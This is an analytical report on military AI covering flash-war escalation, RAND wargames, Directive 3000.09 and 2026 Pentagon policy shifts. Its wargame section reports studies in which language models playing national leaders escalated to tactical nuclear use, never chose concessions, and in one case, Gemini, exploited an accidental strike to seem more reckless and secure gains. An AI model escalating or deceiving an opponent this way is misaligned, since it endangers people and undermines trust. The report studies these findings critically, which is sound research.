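Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, has done much to popularise the idea of a flash war, a rapid escalation caused by automated systems reacting to each other before people can intervene. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described armed forces having to go faster to keep up with their rivals, and compared this with stock trading, where people cannot intervene within milliseconds. Each side may prefer to keep people in control but automate anyway because it expects the other to automate. In Foreign Policy (2018), he added that regulators have introduced circuit breakers in markets, which halt trading in a share when its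 price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have nothing similar.

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) distinguishes two ways a flash war could begin. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody intended, such as a software fault that makes a patrol drone fire. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate action that one side did not expect the other to find escalatory. For example, a commander might send drones closer to an enemy ship just to get a better look, and the ship's automatic defences might treat them as an attack. Sacks also thinks leaders may take more risks when the losses would be machines instead of people.

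The danger could extend to nuclear weapons even if people keep control of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how a government that feared losing a fast conventional war might prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire them. Either step would leave less time to discover a false alarm.

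Sacks does not think autonomy always makes a crisis more dangerous. He imagines a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that fire at any foreign vessel within a set distance. If the weapons work reliably and the other side knows the distance, its captains can stay beyond it, and no frightened sailor will fire early. This is plausible, but it requires each side to reveal how its weapons behave. Sacks notes that the United States and China have prioritized secrecy instead.

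### Where the comparison breaks down

Everyone in the E-mini market traded through one exchange, which could stop them all at the same moment, so nobody lost by stopping first. Enemies have no shared operator that can stop both sides. If one side pauses, the fighting ends only if the other side's system was merely reacting to it. If the enemy is attacking deliberately, the side that pauses may lose a ship, and the officer who has to decide may not know which is happening. A sinking also cannot be reversed afterwards, whereas the exchanges were able to cancel the worst trades.

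The clash in Iraq in which an American F-16 disabled a Patriot radar did not escalate. Both crews belonged to the same coalition, so their commanders could resolve it afterwards.

Two rival navies' autonomous systems may also interact for the first time during a crisis, whereas the programs in the E-mini market had traded together every day.

Physical limits make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Electronic jamming, cyberattacks and guns at close range could allow an exchange every two seconds. But a drone flying at 40 metres per second needs more than four minutes to cover ten kilometres, so twenty such exchanges would take about 83 minutes, long enough for someone to make a phone call. This assumes that each side waits for the drones to arrive before replying. A system that fires as soon as it detects a launch could reply within seconds.

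Ammunition also runs out, whereas traders can resell the same contract indefinitely. Suppose the first action in the model is the launch of a single drone, $k$ is 1.2 and each side has 50 drones. The side that fired first would run out after 32 seconds. By then the two sides would have launched nearly all 100 drones, so the limit would shorten the battle but would not keep it from being serious.

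Political leaders would still decide whether to widen the war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis, and that nobody had properly tested the predictions of escalation. In its own exercises with 29 national security professionals, knowing a rival's AI capabilities made no significant difference to the players' crisis strategy. But the players made decisions at a human pace, so the exercises could not show how two automated systems would react to each other.

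Horowitz makes a similar argument, based on armed forces' interest in having weapons that work and leaders who can control escalation. He expects governments to take fewer risks with AI when they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Less secure nuclear powers may be more tempted to take those risks.

Past incidents partly support the critics. The United States did not go to war with Iraq over the mistaken attack on USS Stark, nor did Iran go to war with the United States over Flight 655. Governments have avoided a larger war after terrible errors when they did not want one. A flash battle is therefore much more plausible than a flash war, although a battle that killed hundreds of sailors in under a minute would leave leaders with fewer options and angrier publics.

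### Substitutes for the halt

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania has proposed adapting the stock market's circuit breakers for military AI. With no shared operator to halt both sides, each would have to build the halt into its own weapons. A system could stop after a set number of engagements or a set time, until a person renewed its authority to fire. In the model with $k = 1.2$, stopping after five exchanges would make the last reply about 2.5 times as strong as the first action, instead of 38 times.

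An army can adopt such limits without a treaty or any trust in its enemy, and the draft rules negotiated in Geneva in 2026 include limits on scale and duration. But a ship's gun that must stop after three engagements can't shoot down a fourth missile. It would make sense to set generous limits for weapons that only shoot down incoming missiles, since destroying a missile gives the other side little to retaliate for. Weapons that attack ships, launchers or people need much tighter limits.

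Rivals could also agree in advance on how to handle accidents. Horowitz and Scharre proposed confidence-building measures in *AI and international stability* (2021), such as sharing information and giving notice about AI-enabled systems, to make inadvertent conflict less likely. One model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to prevent misunderstandings between their navies. Horowitz thinks the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and has suggested a similar one for incidents involving autonomous systems.

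The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), where Scharre works, has examined what such measures might contain. States could share the results of accident investigations, give uncrewed vehicles signals or markings that show their level of autonomy, and restrict some of them in particular areas. The area restrictions look easiest to check, because radar can show that a drone has entered a zone but not whether a person is controlling it. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the feasibility of arms control depends partly on whether compliance can be verified, how clear it is what is forbidden, and how many countries must take part. An incidents agreement could start with two countries, but its signatories would have to accept much of what they told each other without being able to verify it.

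Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He also warns that sharing information could expose a weapon's capabilities or help a rival improve its own. The idea remains a proposal, and few people had worked on it when the charity Founders Pledge granted CNAS $100,000 to explore it. After a workshop partly funded by the grant, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

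An incidents agreement could not stop a 40-second exchange, but it could help in the hours afterwards, when one government says its drones fired by mistake and the other has to decide whether to believe it. Horowitz notes how hard it is to show that a software failure was an accident. A government that had already told its rival about the system and admitted to earlier failures would have a better chance of convincing it.

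## Wargames with autonomous forces and language models

Nobody has observed a flash war, so researchers use wargames to study the danger. Players act as governments or commanders and work through an invented crisis move by move. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the best-known game with autonomous forces, which comes from RAND, a non-profit American research organisation. In newer games, language models play the leaders.

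### A blockade that made no sense

RAND set its game in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would also make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

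The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the wargame's moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This did little harm, because China had hardly modernised its carriers. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

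Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to submarine warfare, used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies decided to tolerate no more and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board.

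Those were the first deaths. Wong's team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but she recalled that "it was a different game after that." China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking its carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines had escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. The Sasakawa account, however, doesn't tie any particular move to speed. It puts more weight on the Americans' failure to understand the AI's blockade and on how minor a step it seemed to attack machines with nobody on board. The allies sank the submarine deliberately, but China apparently did not expect that destroying uncrewed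 ships and aircraft would lead to the loss of one of its crews. This fits the definition of inadvertent escalation well, though more time to think would not necessarily have prevented it.

RAND also distinguished between who makes the decisions and who is in the line of fire. It judged escalation least likely when people decide and machines do most of the fighting, because people can intervene and losing machines is easier to accept. The worst combination is machines deciding while people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States mostly used the first arrangement and China the second. China's choices were riskier but gave it the initiative, and Japan and the United States spent much of the game reacting.

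### Autonomy as a signal

Players changed the autonomy settings on their systems to signal resolve and commitment. The logic is similar to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. A captain who has switched his defences to automatic can no longer hesitate at the last second, so his threat to fire is more believable.

Setting a ship to automatic mode works as a signal only if the other side notices and understands it. A ship looks much the same in automatic mode as in manual, and China did nothing when the allies tried this in the wargame. If the signal fails, the ship is still in automatic mode and could misidentify targets, as Patriot crews risked doing in Iraq. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment.

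Signals of restraint may be harder still, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding them. This is a judgement about future systems, which the game did not measure. Burgess Laird, one of the study's co-authors, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). One side slows its attacks to show that it is willing to talk, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity treat the lull as an opening and attack harder.

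People also misread lulls, but someone can phone a general to explain that a lull is deliberate. An autonomous weapon can act on such a message only if someone has given it a way to receive the message and a rule for responding. A rule that made weapons stop firing whenever the enemy stopped would be simple to write, but an enemy who knew about it could use the pause to reload.

### One game

Wong cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. Games are good at revealing such things, and RAND's game revealed several, including a blockade whose purpose the other side could not work out.

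One game isn't enough to tell how likely any of them are. One escalation in one game is statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. Different players might have ignored the cargo ship. No second group played through the same crisis with ordinary crewed forces, so nobody knows whether they would have reached the same outcome.

Games also give players a strong bias toward action that real leaders don't share, as League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They see language models as a way around another problem with human games, which are too expensive to repeat often enough.

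### Payne's nuclear crises

Current research on language models as leaders largely starts from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a study in which language models ran invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

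Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) describes a more elaborate version. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. They chose their actions privately and simultaneously, and an action did not have to match the announcement.

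The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, adapted from one the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne scored them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only written descriptions. He distinguished tactical nuclear weapons, which the models used mainly against forces in the disputed territory, from strategic attacks on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

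| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

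Models reached strategic nuclear war three times: Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Payne had built in a small chance that the program would replace a player's action with a more escalatory one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised attack. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into a full nuclear exchange.

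GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. In open-ended games it lost all four of its matches against the other models, and its median peak on the ladder was 175. In scenarios with a time limit it won six out of eight, and the median was 900. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look like a very cautious adviser. Claude won six out of six matches without a deadline but only two out of six with one, partly because it kept treating GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

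The deadlines came with particular scenarios, though, including one about a regime's survival and another about fear of a first strike. The stakes therefore changed along with the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two. A deadline also ends the game. Two games finished with a nuclear strike on the final turn, when there was no next turn in which to suffer retaliation, lose allies or face a public that had not wanted the war. A simulation that stops there leaves out much of what makes real leaders hesitate.

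### Why the losing side never gave way

Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in roughly 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting line, in 6.9% of decisions.

Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The instructions may also be a large part of the reason. One scenario included a sentence warning the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited it when explaining why it had to press its advantage. The games also had winners and losers, which may have discouraged surrender.

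League and Dawson's test gives some support to this suspicion. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis and let the models set their own aims and write any move they liked. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models started using nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

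League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, with freely written moves and no set goal. They say they don't know which difference mattered. Other researchers they discuss blame the models' training text, which contains plenty of Cold War writing about coercion and relatively little about backing down. More runs of the same setup would not settle this, because repetition reduces random error but not bias. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model, changing the goal and the form of the moves separately.

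If the goal turns out to be the cause, that would mean the models have no general tendency to choose nuclear war. Anyone planning to use them would still have reason to worry, because an army would almost certainly give its system a goal.

### The same decision without the game

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026, consists of 9,514 prompts and has no opponent who moves, no final turn and no winner. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the prompts vary these by substituting different countries and adding sentences about the stakes. Of the scenarios, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about building nuclear weapons, stopping other countries from building them, and arms control.

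In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country does not explain the difference. Almost all of these answers recommended threats. Fewer than 2% of any model's answers recommended nuclear use, and none of Claude's did.

Payne's 95% and this 2% look irreconcilable, but they count different things. His figure is the share of games in which anybody used a nuclear weapon at any point, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

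$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

so counting by game accounts for a good part of the difference. It doesn't account for all of it. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision, and in a real game the decisions aren't independent, since one side's strike makes the other's more likely.

Both studies included GPT-5.2, which makes the comparison more useful. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the model's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points. In Payne's games with deadlines, it used nuclear weapons every time. Telling the model that survival is at stake evidently has much less effect than putting it in a losing position with a few turns left against an opponent who keeps escalating.

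Across the studies, models threatened nuclear force quite readily but mostly held back from the most extreme option available. A model's behaviour in one setting was also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. For example, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of the benchmark's crises, more than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of answers. The findings differ on the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons at all. Jensen and colleagues' results are consistent with it, whereas Payne's models mostly treated tactical nuclear use as another step in the fighting.

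A fixed menu of options can distort the answers in either study. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. In arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Some apparent refusals to cooperate may therefore have occurred because the models had to answer yes or no. Payne's menu did offer concessions, so a limited menu is a weaker explanation for his results.

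### Comparison with people

Neither study had people play the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues left out human players because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a great many of them.

Two other games compared people with models, with opposite results. Payne describes a US-China crisis game without nuclear options in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, saying that the models could be more aggressive and that their choices shifted with the scenario. But in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human team was more aggressive. It threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed wider sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait,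 while the AI's advice was reactive and aimed to minimize confrontation.

A single game with one human team is weak evidence about people in general, and the models and instructions differed between the two. There is not yet good evidence that language models as a class are more or less warlike than the people they would advise.

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne thinks human fear may partly explain this, including in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models can discuss nuclear war without feeling fear. He also warns that the historical record is short and contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. Stanislav Petrov's doubts about the Soviet alarm in 1983 came from both feeling and knowledge of the wider situation, and a model could in principle have that knowledge.

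### From the leader's choice to the weapon's

An autonomous weapon chooses which object to attack, not whether to blockade or surrender, and Phalanx doesn't contain a language model. Payne's 95% therefore doesn't measure how often a drone will attack the wrong truck, and the targeting benchmarks can't be used to predict what a president would do after such an attack.

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes another RAND exercise, in which players fought small ground battles between American and Russian forces, first in a baseline game and then with AI-equipped vehicles. The rules included jamming, and the enemy could easily exploit the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles, more so than those of autonomous or crewed ones. This gives armies a practical reason to prefer full autonomy. Players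 often used the robotic vehicles as armed scouts and as bait.

Using a robot as bait makes sense in a battle that has already started. In a crisis short of war, the bait may draw the first shot, and a leader then has to decide how to interpret it.

Laird describes another way a tactical decision could raise the risk of nuclear war. In his hypothetical war in the Baltic region around 2030, NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to help drive back a Russian invasion. Because Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks, Russian leaders might conclude that NATO was trying to disable their nuclear weapons and feel pressure to use them while they still could. The danger would be the same even if each swarm hit only the targets its commanders had approved.

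The US-China game that compared models with experts came closest to joining the two levels. Players first advised on whether to let a new weapon fire automatically or use it only for targeting. In the second move, they learned that the president had chosen automatic fire and that the weapon had misfired, causing Chinese casualties. They then had to recommend what to do about China's response. But the misfire was scripted, so the game could test reactions to an accident but not how likely one was.

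Payne's accident rule has the same limitation, though it shows what can happen after an accident. Only the player whose action had gone wrong knew it was an accident, and models sometimes exploited this. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to secure its gains. If a government did the same after its drones misfired, any later claim of an accident would be much harder to believe.

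To connect the levels properly, researchers would have to simulate both the weapons and the leaders. The simulated weapons would detect, misidentify and fire at realistic speeds, including at each other, so that feedback like that in the flash crash could develop. The leaders, whether people, models or people advised by models, would get late and incomplete reports. Researchers could let the weapons fire automatically in half of the runs and require a person's approval in the other half, keeping everything else the same. They could then count how often each version ended in a war that neither side intended.

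## The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons

The US armed forces are allowed to field weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It sets conditions for designing and testing these weapons and, outside a few exempt categories, requires three senior officials to approve each one twice. In 2026 the Trump administration changed several related policies and ordered an update to the directive.

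The Pentagon issued the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2012), in November 2012. A revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, and considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

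### What the directive requires

The central rule requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate it. The directive does not define "appropriate". In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Mako and Al-Thani explain that American officials deliberately chose a flexible word because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission. A system that shoots down drones in a dangerous area may need less human input at the time of use than an explosive drone circling over a city.

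That is a reasonable argument against a single standard, since one strict enough for the city could leave a ship defenceless. But two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon without either clearly breaking the rule. The judgment can also come long before the shot. A commander who picks the area, the type of target and the hour has exercised some judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

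A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Because the limits are whatever the commander intends, the rule would allow ten minutes over a harbour and might allow a week over a province.

The directive's testing rules require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If the software changes after the main operational tests, they must check that its safety features still work. The rules also require monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. Patriot needed this kind of testing before it went to Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. However, the directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for reducing unintended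 engagements to "acceptable levels", and says this does not mean never attacking anything.

Finally, the relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, to a degree that depends on how much harm a mistake could do. This requirement supports traceability, but it doesn't expressly require a log of every engagement. It is also unclear what personnel must be able to explain. An engineer might accurately describe how a neural network learned to recognise trucks without knowing why it picked one particular truck.

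### Who has to approve a weapon

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also check the test results, the training and a legal review.

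Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- **Supervised defences for places with people**, such as a crewed ship or a base, if they attack only materiel (equipment) and the attack is sudden or massed.
- **Supervised defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels**, again only against materiel.
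- **Non-lethal weapons that use no physical force**, such as jammers, against materiel.

The rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply to all four. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for other weapons too if there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records that Congress has since passed a section on notification of these waivers.

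Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons have been through the review.

### A ship's missile defence

Suppose the Navy builds a system that fires small guided interceptors at missiles approaching a crewed destroyer. The captain switches it to automatic when an attack seems likely, and an operator can stop the system.

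The system is autonomous because in automatic mode it selects and engages missiles without further input. It qualifies for an exemption from the senior review because an operator supervises it, the ship is crewed, the targets are missiles and there is very little time to respond. The Navy would record its reasons for claiming the exemption, and would still have to test the system, train the crew and get a legal review. The captain would exercise judgment by deciding when to use automatic mode and which directions it covers.

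This is a sensible result for a weapon that shoots only at missiles. But the directive leaves unclear what counts as supervision, because it requires that operators be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" without setting a minimum time for them to do so. In the earlier example of a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second, the crew had about half a second to decide, which is too short for anyone to check a target. An operator might stop the system after its first mistake, but that would be far too late if the mistake was shooting down an airliner rather than wasting an interceptor.

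The term "materiel" is also ambiguous. The directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary for the definition and does not address aircraft with people inside. If the Navy later set the system to shoot at aircraft as well as missiles, it could argue that aircraft are equipment, so the exemption still applied.

A new system like Patriot would probably also be exempt if it defended troops at a fixed site under an operator's supervision. The directive's general rules on testing and training address what went wrong in 2003, but no senior official outside the normal purchasing process would have to confirm that the Army had followed them.

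### A drone that hunts vehicles in a city

Suppose the Army wants a drone that flies to a city district, searches for up to half an hour for a certain model of military truck, and dives at the first one it finds. The drone has to work even if the enemy jams its radio link.

Whether this drone is autonomous depends on what the operator selected. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a particular model of tank, so a drone sent after any truck of one model is autonomous. It is not defending anything, so no exemption applies and it needs both senior reviews.

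Suppose instead that the operator watched three trucks drive into the district 20 minutes earlier and sends the drone after those three. The operator has selected a specific group, so the Army could call the same drone semi-autonomous. If it intended to use the drone only in this way, it could skip the review. By the time the drone arrives, the three trucks may have left and a different one may be parked there. For weapons that find their target after launch, the directive relies on tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view. It sets no minimum probability and no limit on the age of the operator's information. A drone classed as semi-autonomous could therefore select and attack a truck that the operator never chose.

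If the drone goes to review, the officials must decide whether choosing a district, a model and a half-hour is an appropriate level of human judgment. They could approve it or insist that a person look at each truck before the strike, and the directive would support either decision. They would also have to consider the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which are part of the directive and call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. A jammed drone can't receive an order to stop, and the directive leaves open whether an automatic cut-off would be enough.

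The half-hour matters a great deal. Suppose the drone sees 40 vehicles a minute and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for its target. If no real target is in the district, it will look at 1,200 vehicles in 30 minutes, and the chance that it attacks a civilian one is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

With a limit of five minutes, the drone will see 200 vehicles and the chance falls to about 18%. The directive requires the drone to stay within the limit the commander chose, but it doesn't require the commander to choose the shorter one. The duty to take precautions under the law of armed conflict might require that. A commander could also keep the drone on weapons hold, so that it could not start an attack on its own.

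Once the Army has approval to use the drone in a desert, it needs a new review if the software, the targets or the surroundings "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Moving to a city clearly meets that test. Retraining the software on new pictures of trucks may or may not, and somebody has to decide every time the developers update it.

### Targeting software

The directive covers only weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets, as Israel's Lavender did, can therefore fall outside it, even though it may influence who dies more than the bomb's guidance does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but the Pentagon would have to decide which software counts, since planners also use ordinary maps and databases to choose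 targets.

A strike in the Iranian city of Minab has drawn attention to this gap. Early in the 2026 war, the United States hit a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation, according to a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV. American forces used AI to help identify targets in Iran, but this does not establish that AI picked the school, and neither report gives any finding from the investigation about AI's role.

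### What changed in 2026

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles.

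Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that this memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The public text does not support that claim. It never mentions human judgment or Directive 3000.09, and it cancels no existing policy by name. The memorandum also has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check.

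Human Rights Watch still had grounds for concern. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, the board could arguably waive parts of it, including the testing rules, whereas the directive's own waiver covers only the senior review. The public text doesn't show whether the board has ever waived any part of the directive.

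In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg's reporters read it and found a chapter on the future that predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would be a move from a human in the loop, which the document describes as current practice, to a human on the loop. The document adds that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for following the law. The chapter is a forecast, and an autonomous weapon that fit it would still have to satisfy the directive.

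Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Another official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, autonomous capabilities have always had a human operator "in the loop". The 2023 directive does not require this, and it sets out an approval process for weapons that attack without an operator's input. The Phalanx gun already works this way against missiles. The statement to Bloomberg could still be accurate if "AI technologies" excludes older automated weapons like the Phalanx, but it describes the Pentagon's current practice, not what its rules would allow.

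President Trump ordered the most direct change on 5 June. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The update has to fit the memorandum's policy that AI systems should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop can do. It never mentions "human judgment", so the next version of the directive could drop the phrase without contradicting the memorandum, though the memorandum doesn't require this.

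The order also shows that the directive was still in force after January, since Trump asked for an update to it. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The unpublished targeting doctrine shows that the Pentagon can change important guidance without telling the public. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS he was not very worried about an update, because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work. The armed forces do have a strong interest in that, but the Army had the same interest when it trained Patriot crews to trust their system.

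Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, but it does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. The president can create the command under existing law, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. However, the commander needs Senate confirmation, and some of the planned budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Support in Congress looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's December article *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

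The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly. The same officials would still decide whether to approve autonomous weapons, but they could face more pressure because they would have many more weapons to review and a four-star officer would want them soon. A Senate proposal would also give a similar command authority over operational testing, so the organisation responsible for getting the weapons into service would help judge whether they were ready.

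### Who sets the limits: the Anthropic dispute

Hegseth's January memorandum also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose AI models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then signed an agreement with OpenAI that included the "any lawful use" terms and, according to the Lieber Institute article, also referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

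The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command, not the supplier, should limit what soldiers do with a product. The June memorandum made this general policy, requiring officials to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. An army also can't plan operations around a product its supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war.

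However, a supplier may know better than its customer where the product fails, and companies in other industries refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe. The directive's tests ought to settle whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. But the "any lawful use" clause is a weaker limit than the directive, because a use can be lawful and still break Pentagon policy. A company that accepts the clause is trusting the Pentagon to follow its own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

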